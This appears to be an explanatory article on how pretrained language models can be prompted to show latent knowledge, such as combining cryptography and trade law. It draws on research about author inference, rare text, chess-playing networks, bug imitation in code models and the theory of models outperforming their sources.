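# Prompting pretrained language models for knowledge and skills that no single author combines

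## What does it mean to draw a rare capability out of a pretrained model?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on trillions of words written by millions of people. Some of those people know cryptography and others know international law, so a model that has learned from both literatures has the material for answers that hardly anyone could write alone. It may not produce such an answer, though, because it was trained to continue each text as the likely author would have, and the likely author of a page on treaties is not a cryptographer. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show a capability it already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

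### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, the model makes these predictions at every position in an enormous collection of text. Its loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was a half, and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows in the training text, so training favours truth and quality only to the extent that they make a continuation more common.

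To generate text, software draws one token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, and the model gives 0.6 to the popular one, 0.3 to a common error and 0.1 to the expert's. At a temperature of 0.5, these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Close to zero, the software always picks the popular answer. As Abreu, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), low temperature returns the most probable output. This helps only when the most probable output is the good one. In the example, a lower temperature makes the expert's answer less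 likely, while a higher one makes it more likely along with other improbable answers. Neither makes it the most likely answer, which would require changing the probabilities the model produces.

### Base models and prompts

A *base model* has been pretrained but not yet trained further to act as an assistant. A *post-trained model* has had that further training, on instructions, human preferences or tasks with a reward, and the familiar chat products all use post-trained models. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow instructions, but according to *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), it also alters the model's linguistic profile. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a large reasoning model, says that the stage before post-training gives the model broad knowledge and predictive competence but does not specify how it should behave.

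A base model has no built-in notion of a request, so anyone who wants something from it writes the beginning of a document and lets the model continue. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this method to study how base models describe themselves. Base models have no training in taking turns, so instead of asking a question, the researchers wrote openings in which a speaker starts to describe himself and let the model finish. They also pushed the model's internal activity in a direction extracted from its post-trained version. The completions then tended to come out in the voice of helpful human types, and the paper concludes that the assistant character draws mainly on human characters the model had already learned in pretraining.

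Writing the opening of a document is a form of *conditioning*, which changes the model's predictions by changing the text before them while the weights stay fixed. The model computes P(continuation | prompt), and the prompter controls the prompt. Given only a question about treaty law, a base model might continue with more exam questions. If the same question appears under a law firm's letterhead, a legal opinion is a more natural continuation.

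### Elicitation and teaching

One good answer could be luck, so "a capability the model already has" needs a definition. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of queries and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. A capability is *latent* if prompting, or steering of the kind just described, can bring it out, and *absent* if the model would need training to acquire it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction in terms of probability. Elicitation makes behaviours that the model can already reach more likely, and creation enlarges the set that it can reach.

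The distinction between drawing out a latent capability and teaching a new one is clear in theory but hard to apply in practice. Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) that a model with a latent capability and a model without it can start from identical scores. They propose to tell the cases apart by measuring how many bits of information about the task further training adds to the weights. They argue that the difference matters because a latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it. How much of post-training is elicitation remains disputed. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends the view that most of it is.

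Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, but the prompt itself can supply information. If it includes the text of a relevant treaty or a worked example of the reasoning, some of the answer comes from the person who wrote the prompt rather than from pretraining.

### What "rare" can mean

In the simplest sense, a fact or skill is rare when the training data contain few examples of it. Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, differ in rarity. People on Internet forums use the thirteen-place version, rot-13, to hide spoilers. The two-place version is no harder, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Embers of Autoregression* that rot-13 is about 60 times more common in Internet text.

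In a *rare combination*, by contrast, each part may be very common and well covered in text, but the parts seldom or never appear together in one author's work. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a cryptographer and a lawyer who reason together about the legality of an "algorithmic embargo". They argue that a language model learns to mimic a group of people rather than one person, so both specialists are in some sense present.

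"Rare" can also refer to quality, when a model's answer is better than anything its sources would have written. Abreu and colleagues use the term *transcendence* for when a model outscores all its sources. This could in principle happen even on ordinary trivia, if the sources make different mistakes.

More training data is the obvious remedy when the relevant knowledge is scarce. It may not help at all when two bodies of knowledge are each abundant in the data but never appear together.

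### Unusual prompts, unusual tasks, unusual answers

People often describe a hard request as *out-of-distribution*, meaning that it has little or no probability in the training data. The term is of little use unless one specifies what is improbable. In tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both post-trained models, McCoy and colleagues separately varied the probability of the task, the answer and the input. For the answers and inputs, they started with 100 sentences from online news, replaced words with grammatical but unexpected ones to make less probable versions, and then shuffled the words in those versions to make improbable ones. Some of their figures for GPT-4 follow.

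| What varies | Test | Accuracy, common case | Accuracy, rare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Translating into Pig Latin, in its usual form or an unusual variant | 42% | 23% |
| The answer | Reversing a list of words to give a likely or an unlikely sentence | 97% | 53% |
| The input | Encoding a likely or an unlikely sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

Language models reverse text and decode ciphers more accurately when the answer is a likely piece of text, which is odd because these tasks have exactly one right result, however plausible it is as English. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises P(input | output) × P(output). If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every candidate but one. Because it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several candidates remain possible,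 and the second factor favours those that read like normal text. When given an ordinary sentence encoded by shifting each letter twelve places, GPT-4 returned a fluent remark about being unprepared for the apocalypse. On rot-13, its decoding accuracy was 51% when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for models, not impossible, and they deliberately used the simplest prompts. Their improbable answers are also improbable as strings of words, since they are shuffled sentences or near gibberish. A legal argument that depends on a fact about ciphers can be ordinary prose from one sentence to the next, even though the idea is unusual. It seems plausible that models favour expected ideas as well as expected wording, but these experiments do not test that.

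### A question for two specialists

Suppose a government bans the export of a new encryption algorithm, and someone asks whether the ban is lawful. A lawyer will know that the relevant trade treaty allows such a ban only if, say, it is necessary for the country's security, and will know how tribunals have interpreted "necessary". A cryptographer will know whether an equivalent algorithm is already public, and whether a competent programmer could rewrite the banned one so that it no longer meets the ban's definition. A good answer applies the legal test to the technical facts. If anyone abroad can download a substitute, the ban protects very little, so it is hard to defend as necessary.

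The prompt is a plain English question of a kind that journalists ask, and judging whether a measure is lawful is a common task. The answer is unlikely, though, because it requires both a technical step that most people who write about trade law would stop short of and a treaty that most cryptographers would never reach. The combination has some precedent. When the United States restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, lawyers and cryptographers argued over the policy at length. A real test would need a case too new or too specific for the literature from that debate to have settled.

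For an attempt to succeed, the model should be able to answer both halves of the question when someone asks them separately. If it gets the treaty wrong on its own, it lacks the knowledge, and rewording the prompt won't fix that. The prompt should not supply the treaty rule or the fact about the algorithm, or hint that one decides the other. The answer should include the step that connects them. A correct paragraph on ciphers followed by a correct paragraph on treaties does not combine the two skills, though a hurried reader may think it does. Specialists from both fields should accept the reasoning, and it should hold up when someone rewords the question. One good answer in a hundred attempts would still be interesting, since it would suggest that the model can produce the output, but it would not count as a capability in the sense of *The Master Key Hypothesis*.

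### What a base model contains in 2026

All of this assumes that people wrote a base model's training text, which used to be nearly true. Web sources made up roughly 85% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, according to AI Engineer's *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI. Singh argues that developers have since shifted the mix towards code and science and, at many companies, towards text written by other models. He favours synthetic data himself, so the developers' own reports are better evidence.

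Microsoft's report supports his first point. Of the 30 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run, code made up 54.6%, science and engineering 15.8% and web text 14.9%. These figures slightly exaggerate the contrast with GPT-3, because Microsoft files mathematical and scientific web pages under their subjects rather than under web text. On the second point, Microsoft AI did the opposite. It used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to filter such text out of what it collected.

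NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a base model trained on 20 trillion tokens. Web material, including both filtered pages and synthetic text, makes up about 49% of the first phase of training and 38% of the second. The mix also includes question-and-answer examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning, which developers once kept for post-training. NVIDIA generated more questions from the training portions of public test sets, but not from the held-out test portions. When it trained an existing base model for another 100 billion tokens with such data included, the model's score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9.

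Law is one of the subjects NVIDIA treated this way. It had one of Alibaba's Qwen models write 5.4 million summaries of court decisions, and it built sets of questions about contract clauses, jurisdiction and nationality law. In a trial on a smaller model, these data raised average accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, from 64.6 to 74.7. One of the added sets has LegalBench in its name, so part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with the form of the questions.

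Other developers fall between these two. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's largest model. About 6.5 trillion of these are web documents that a model rephrased, some of them into questions and answers. If all of the synthetic text went into the 20-trillion-token mix from which Arcee drew its training data, it made up about two-fifths of that mix. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filtering out mass-produced and templated web pages, but also adding agentic data, which trains models to act with tools, in a late stage before post-training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports removing model-written text "with limited information gain", such as the output of weaker models, rather than all model-written text. Developers also reuse synthetic data from others. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports training on a synthetic instruction set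 that NVIDIA had generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models and then published.

Early exposure to fine-tuning data can make a base model look better than it is. SII and Xinxu AI put 134 billion tokens of agentic data into the long-context stage of a base model's pretraining. In *No Second Run* (2026), they warn that mixing in fine-tuning data too early can raise a model's current scores but limit what later training could achieve.

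The description "trained on human text" thus fits Microsoft's base model, to the extent that its filters work, but only partly fits NVIDIA's or Arcee's. Synthetic text weakens the premise that no single author combines certain knowledge and skills, because its author is a model that has learned from both the cryptographers and the lawyers. Rephrasing probably adds few new combinations, since it restates one page at a time. Freely generated questions and explanations might add more. We can't tell from a breakdown by source, such as Microsoft's, how often a single document combines two distant fields.

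Older base models are less likely to have been trained on other models' output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation* prefers OpenAI's davinci-002 for this reason, noting that such training cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama. But older models are also much weaker, so such a model may fail to combine two fields only because it lacks knowledge of one of them. NVIDIA has released training data along with its base model, so an experimenter who believes that a prompt has drawn out a new combination can at least search that data for a document that already contains it.

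## Why would a model not show what it knows?

A model that has learned both halves of an answer may still fail to produce the whole. One explanation is *author inference*, in which the model implicitly estimates from the context what kind of writer produced the text and continues as that writer would, including the writer's gaps and mistakes. Another is that a statistical learner handles uncommon facts, tasks and answers badly because it has seen few examples of them, whoever the writer is supposed to be. (A model may also lack the internal computation that would join two facts, which is a separate problem.) A new context can change the inferred author, but it can't bring out a fact that the model barely learned.

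### Text as a mixture of authors

For an ideal predictor of text by many people, the probability of a continuation is a weighted average over everyone who might have written the context:

p(next text | context) = sum over authors a of p(a | context) × p(next text | a, context)

The first factor is the probability that author a wrote the context, and the second is the probability that this author would continue it with the given text. Suppose that 1% of the people who might have written a page about an encryption ban know both cryptography and trade law, and that they give an answer combining the two with probability 0.9, while everyone else gives it with probability 0.001. The combined answer then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1%. If a different context raises the share of authors who know both fields to 60%, the probability rises to about 54%, although the model's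 weights and each author's knowledge stay the same.

If each answer has a 1% chance of combining both fields, someone who draws 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one that does, but must then pick it out from nearly 300 others. Once the model happens to write such an answer, the text is evidence about its author. Joint authors account for nine-tenths of that 1%, so by the formula, the author is now 90% likely to be one of them, and the next paragraphs will tend to draw on both fields.

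People who experimented with GPT-3 in its first years came to much the same view by reading its outputs. The continuations of a single prompt looked like the work of the different people who might have written it, rather than one person's successive drafts. Each imitation is narrow, but a model trained on Wikipedia, scientific papers and public code has taken in more than any reader could, so someone who tries many prompts can draw out more than any one person knows. It is much more likely that no single context gives access to all of this knowledge at once than that the weights store it in compartments that always match the boundaries between people.

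*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) turned the idea into two testable claims. Language models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and these representations influence the text the models generate next. To illustrate both claims, Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles from an artificial encyclopedia. Each article lists ten propositions by one unnamed author. A third of the authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a set B, and a third believe everything in both sets, even where they conflict. A simple linear classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time.

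In the encyclopedia example, a few propositions from A are also enough to make a joint author unlikely. Suppose that A and B are equally large and have nothing in common, and that authors pick their propositions at random. A joint author will open with five propositions from A in only one of 32 articles. After that opening, an ideal predictor gives the joint author a probability of 1 in 33, even if joint authors wrote a third of the encyclopedia. The chance that the next proposition comes from B is then about 1.5%. If joint authors had written only 1% of the articles, it would be about 0.03%. In the same way, several pages about trade law alone make it less likely that the author is about to bring up ciphers.

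### Do models track how good a writer is?

Andreas designed his encyclopedia so that inferring the author would help a model predict the text. For evidence from real text, he points to a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and the researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that neuron's value.

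A reviewer's opinion of a product is an attitude, but the question here is about competence, which is easy to measure in chess because players have Elo ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small GPT-style networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games. The training data included the moves but not the ratings. Karvonen then fitted linear classifiers, known as probes, to the networks' internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The best probe on the larger network was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network of the same size, so training added considerably to what a probe can detect from the raw moves.

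Karvonen tested whether the network uses this estimate when it plays. He derived a "skill vector", in one version by subtracting the network's average activity in 2,000 games between weak players from its average activity in 2,000 games between strong ones. He then added the vector to the network's activity, or subtracted it, during 5,000 games against Stockfish, a chess program, on its weakest setting. In some matches, each game started after 20 random moves. The larger network won the following shares of its games.

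| Starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the network treats a game with 20 random moves as one between weak players, so it predicts weak moves. The random opening lowers the network's performance by about 53 percentage points, and adding the vector recovers half of that without giving the network any new chess knowledge. This result is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that inferring the author can hide a model's ability. The rest of the loss could remain because such positions are unfamiliar or because the vector is crude. On a standard board there was little to recover. The average player in the training data was stronger than the network, so the network's own ability was probably the limit.

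*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tests whether imitating a weak player removes a network's knowledge or only changes how the network uses it. The network, Maia-2, predicts the move that a human of a given rating would make, mistakes included. The rating is one of its inputs, so the experiment does not test whether the network can infer skill. The researchers chose positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and this hardly varied with the rating. Information about the threat was present in the network even when it chose a move that failed to address it.

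They then retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal state into a move. In the lowest rating band, the model then chose the best move in 82.8% of new positions, up from 14.4%. A last layer trained only on internal states from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without training on low-rating states. The retraining did not make Maia-2 stronger in general. The researchers trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions that depended on other concepts. The probes also covered only what is visible on the current board, not plans several moves deep.

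The most efficient way for a network to imitate chess players of many levels may be to analyse each position once, competently, and then adjust its choice of move to the player. If language models do something similar with writers, a layman's answer from a model would be weak evidence of what its weights contain. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work this way, and they point out that proficiency and knowledge are both much harder to measure in language than in chess.

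The nearest recent evidence in language comes from post-trained models and concerns the person who asks the question. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) compares the activity of three instruction-tuned models on sentences in which a user claims long study of a topic and sentences in which the user claims to be a beginner. Adding the difference to a model's activity made its answers to professional questions more complex, and subtracting it made them simpler. This shows that these models represent a person's competence and adapt their writing to it. The paper measures complexity by word length, word familiarity and sentence length, so it does not show whether the answers became more accurate. Such a representation would matter more in a base model, because the person who asks and the character who answers are often the same in the documents it continues,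 whereas they are different in a chat. The estimate of competence can also respond to the wrong cues, since details such as a user's income or ethnicity shifted it in some of the models.

### Bad code after bad code

If a model tracks the skill of programmers, it should write worse code after bad code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes this behaviour in Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code and that was still close to a base model. When a user's code contains subtle mistakes, Codex may suggest code that looks good but is wrong, even though it can write better code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, discusses the same experiment. Larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on prompts with and without bugs was wider. The study attributes this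 to unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the training data tends to precede more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data better will also reproduce this pattern better.

Later tests found large effects but are harder to interpret. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed operators in the opening lines of programming problems and had models complete the functions. A single such change cut the pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half. A programmer who noticed the altered line could often work around it and still write a correct function. But a model can fail this test without imitating a poor programmer, by writing the standard solution as though the line were unaltered.

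Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on code from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. Where programmers had once made a mistake, the models were almost as likely to write buggy code as correct code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the historical one. An exact match suggests that the model memorized a particular file more than that it made a judgement about the file's author. It might also mean that some mistakes are so natural that people and models make them independently.

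Of the three results, the Codex one best supports author inference, because the gap grew with model size. If the bugs merely confused the models, we would expect larger models to cope better. But bugs in the prompt may also simply make the task harder. A bug in a different, finished function in the same file is clearer evidence, because it gives information about the programmer without changing the task.

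### Whole authors or separate features

The formula for author inference treats each author as a unit, and a continuation gets probability only from authors who might have written it. A real network may work differently, because it has far too few weights to store millions of individual writers. It presumably learns features that many writers share, such as subject, style and level of skill. If knowledge of ciphers and knowledge of treaties correspond to separate features, a context could activate both, even if no author in the training data combined them. The network would then assign a reasonable probability to an answer that is almost impossible under the formula. The skill vector in Karvonen's networks and the neuron in the review model are both shared features, since neither identifies an individual author. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of the text people produce,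 and smoothing moves some probability onto text that nobody wrote.

How freely features combine may depend on how they occurred together in training. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested a related question with four artificial authors who state the results of made-up operations. In one version of the data, two authors are nearly always right about every operation and the other two are nearly always wrong. In the other, each author is right about a different set of operations. The researchers trained a language model on each version, then used probes to predict from its internal activity whether its next answer would be true. The probes did better on the first version, whatever the number of operations, though they did not measure how good the model's answers were. Real expertise looks more like the second version, because the cryptographer is reliable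 on ciphers and unreliable on treaties. A model that learns from specialists may therefore acquire a weaker general feature for "this author is right", and a context that signals competence in one field may do little to bring out competence in the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has argued that training on human text does not limit a model to human ability, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. No one expects a language model to manage this with large primes, so the argument is only about what training rewards. It also applies more to the abilities stored in a model's weights than to its output.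 A model that predicts a weak chess player perfectly must know something about which threats such a player overlooks, but the moves it outputs will overlook them too. If Yudkowsky is right, the gap between what a model could do and what it normally shows may be wider than the formula suggests, because the model may have abilities that none of the people who wrote its training text had.

### Rare answers and altered tasks

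A model can fail even at a task that requires no expertise if the text involved is rare. GPT-4's trouble with unlikely sentences in rot-13, described in the previous section, is one example. In the 2024 journal version of *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues extended the tests to five chat models and eleven tasks. One task was to swap each article in a jumbled sentence with the word before it. GPT-4's accuracy was 83% when the correct result was a likely sentence and 2% when it was an unlikely one.

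Many of the errors show where the answers came from. McCoy and colleagues took an ordinary sentence saying that people's names "were changed for security reasons", replaced "changed" with the grammatical but surprising "chanted", and encoded the result in rot-13. GPT-4 decoded the word as "changed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the expected word in such sentences more often than they decoded them correctly. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which are the numbers people write most. Given one message in a ten-place cipher, which is very rare online, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the Bayesian account given earlier, because a model that can make out almost nothing of the input has to rely on how common different texts are, and famous quotations are very common.

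The same researchers compared familiar tasks with altered versions that are no harder. Any method that decodes text whose letters have been shifted 13 places in the alphabet should work for other shifts. Yet GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in Internet text, and under 3% on all the others. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it may have learned a more general method, but it also did especially well at 13. All five models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. Three of them could often convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, which means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, but did poorly at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

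Pig Latin, a children's code for English, allows a finer comparison because its versions differ only in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, a public collection of training text, the researchers found 68 uses of "-way", 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". They also made up a fifth version, with "-say", which did not occur there. The models' accuracy in translating into each version tended to follow these counts. In contemporaneous work summarised by McCoy and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy when models had to predict the output of code under the false assumption that Python numbers list items from one instead of zero.

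Author inference explains little about most of these results. Anyone who can take the first letter of each word can also take the second, so the model doesn't need to infer a specialist author for the second task. Author inference might explain part of the Python result, because few people write about a version of Python that indexes from one, and a model might treat the odd premise as a mistake.

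Training a model to reason reduces these effects but does not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the study on o1-preview, a post-trained OpenAI model that works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. It did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, scoring 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, but it used far more hidden text for the second-letter acronyms. When the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all begin with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

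o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models would probably score higher on all of this. The direction of the change is informative, though. As a model becomes better at working out what the input implies, the general frequency of an answer should matter less, and that is roughly what happened. These results also come from post-trained models. McCoy and colleagues tried two smaller families of open models, OLMo and Llama 2, but these got 0% on most tasks, which leaves nothing to compare.

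### Facts that few people write down

A model can miss a rare fact because the model never learned it properly or because something more common displaces it when the model answers. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey research on both causes in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. In pretraining, the expected adjustment to the weights from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so a rare fact gets few adjustments, and later ones from more common material can overwrite them. A general guess may also reduce the loss more reliably than the fact itself. The survey's example is a model that has learned to call anyone born in eighteenth-century France a peasant, which is usually right but wrong for the person someone asks about. According to the survey, larger models lose less of this knowledge.

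Sampling may hide a fact even when the model's weights retain it. Many systems use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold and discards the rest. For the question in the previous section, a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the popular answer, 0.3 to a common error and 0.1 to the expert's answer. With a threshold of 0.9, only the first two are kept, so the expert's answer can never appear, no matter how many samples one draws. Anyone who controls the sampling can fix this by raising the threshold. Someone who tests a model through a commercial service may have less control over such settings and could mistake an answer that sampling discarded for one the model doesn't know.

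A model can fail even when the prompt contains the relevant details. Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patient cases, although the prompts described signs and symptoms that a doctor who knew the disease might recognise. The models may not have learned the link well, or they may have answered with a common disease that fits most of the symptoms. The score alone doesn't show which happened.

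When a combination of fields is rare, these mechanisms affect the connection between them. The model may have learned both the treaty rule and the cipher's properties well, but wherever a sentence applying one to the other would fit, more common continuations compete with it.

### When a question has the wrong form for its subject

The phrasing of a question can also affect whether a model retrieves a fact. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, asked whether models associate subjects with the grammatical patterns in which they usually appear. In their opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

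For a controlled test, they fine-tuned base and instruction-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 21,600 examples. The examples paired things such as a place and its country or a book and its author, and each kind of fact had its own grammatical pattern. When a fact appeared in its usual pattern, the models completed more than 90% of the pairs correctly. When the same fact appeared in a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell by roughly 40 to 60 percentage points in most settings. The 13-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, for instance, fell from 94% to 40%. The models could still produce the facts in the familiar pattern, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop. Within a subject, replacing key words with their opposites while keeping the pattern made almost no difference.

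The experiment exaggerates the problem because its training data tied each subject to a single pattern, while real text is more varied. The effect varied among existing models. On a test of sentiment in tweets, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when the researchers used another task's pattern with synonyms. Llama-4-Maverick, a post-trained model, stayed at 33% in the same comparison and lost only three points on a test of logical inference.

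This result fits either explanation. The pattern may signal a kind of author or document, and the model continues accordingly. Or the combination of pattern and fact may be so rare that the model has a poor estimate of what follows. Either explanation suggests a problem for questions that span two fields. Lawyers and cryptographers phrase their questions differently, so a question in legal language may be a poor cue for a fact that the model learned from technical manuals.

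### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations place the loss in different parts of the formula. Author inference puts it in p(a | context), because the model gives little weight to authors who would write the answer. Rarity puts it in p(next text | a, context), because the model has a poor idea of what even the right author would write. In the example at the start of this section, the joint author gives the combined answer with probability 0.9. Suppose the model has seen so little writing by such people that it puts this at 0.05. Raising the joint author's share from 1% to 60% then lifts the combined answer from about 0.15% to about 3%, instead of from 1% to 54%. If strong evidence of a joint author barely helps, the second factor is probably at fault. (How to write a prompt that supplies such evidence is a subject for a later section.)

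Errors are another clue, because under author inference a model should make the mistakes of a plausible author. Andreas gives an example from a post-trained version of GPT-3, in which a man sees a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. If the text describes him as a physicist, the model has him predict that they will fall at the same rate. If he has never seen the demonstration, the model has him predict that the ball will land first, and then adds that this is wrong, so it has the correct physics in both cases. By contrast, when GPT-4 turns "chanted" into "changed", it gives a common sentence that is close to the right one, which is not a typical mistake for a novice at ciphers. The distinction is less useful for factual questions, because a layman's answer is often also the most common one.

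Worked examples also provide a partial test. Several correctly decoded messages in a prompt are good evidence that its author can decode, so if author inference were the whole explanation, unlikely messages should no longer be harder for the model to decode. McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the answer and the frequency of the task still affected accuracy after such examples. Rarity therefore has an effect separate from author inference for ciphers and similar tasks.

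The explanations also imply different predictions about better models. A model that infers authors more accurately should imitate weak ones more faithfully, so the gap between good and bad contexts should grow, as it did with Codex. A model with better estimates of rare text should show a smaller gap between common and rare cases, as o1-preview did on altered tasks. These findings don't contradict each other, since they come from different models, tasks and kinds of training. They suggest that, at least in base models, further progress may solve the problem of rare text sooner than the problem of imitating weak authors.

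Separating the effect of rarity from that of author inference would require control over the training data. Researchers could train small models on artificial text by specialists in two fields, with the same number of combined answers in every version. A few recognisable authors would write all of those answers in one version, and in another the answers would be spread evenly over all the authors. If only rarity matters, the two models should produce combined answers equally often. If author inference matters, the first model should produce them readily after text by the recognisable authors and hardly ever after anyone else's, while the second should produce them at a low but steady rate in every context. Andreas's encyclopedia already has most of what this design needs, since it includes single-field and joint authors in known proportions, and changing those proportions would take little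 computing power. It would still be unclear how far the results apply to large models trained on trillions of words of real text.

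## When can a model outperform every author it learned from?

A model trained to continue text as its authors would can outperform the best of them. It can average out mistakes that different authors make independently, and it can answer each question as people who know the subject would. It may also be able to join facts that no single author had. Abreu and colleagues call these routes *skill denoising*, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. Denoising and selection are easy to demonstrate, but they only produce answers that some author could have given. Combining knowledge that no single author had requires generalization, for which the evidence is much thinner.

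### What the model has to beat

The formal definition of transcendence comes from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answering question x with y, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An author or a model f gives each possible answer a probability f(y | x). Its score on a test is its expected reward, averaged over the test's questions:

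R(f) = average over questions x of [ sum over answers y of f(y | x) × r(x, y) ]

A model that has learned from k authors transcends them if its score is higher than the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ). Each score covers the whole test, so the model doesn't have to answer any particular question better than the author who is best at it. If it equals the lawyer on law and the cryptographer on ciphers, it outscores both on a test that covers the two subjects.

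Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in the simplest case, imitation alone cannot make a model outperform every author it learned from. If every author is equally likely to have answered any given question and the model learns the resulting probabilities perfectly, its probability for each answer is the average of the authors' probabilities. Its score is therefore the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best author's score. A model can exceed that score if its answers are drawn from its probabilities in a different way, which is how denoising works, or if the authors differ in what they write about, which makes selection possible.

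### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose 40% of authors answer a question correctly and the rest split among six wrong answers, with 10% each. A model that has learned these proportions is right 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability before rescaling, which gives 0.16 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. The model is then right 0.16 / 0.22, or about 73%, of the time.

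At temperature T, the odds of the right answer against any one wrong answer are 4^(1/T) to 1, which is 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and over a million to 1 at 0.1. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always gives the right answer. This works like a vote among the authors in which the most common answer wins, even without a majority. If the votes split this way on every question and each author is right on only 40% of them, the model still answers every question correctly.

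Zhang and colleagues show that a model outperforms every author it learned from at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most probable answers score higher than the best author. This can happen with a single author who knows the material but makes random mistakes. It can also happen when each author knows one field and guesses at random in the others. With 100 such authors and ten possible answers, the right answer gets a probability of 0.109, because one author knows it and on average a tenth of the other 99 guess it, while each wrong answer gets 0.099.

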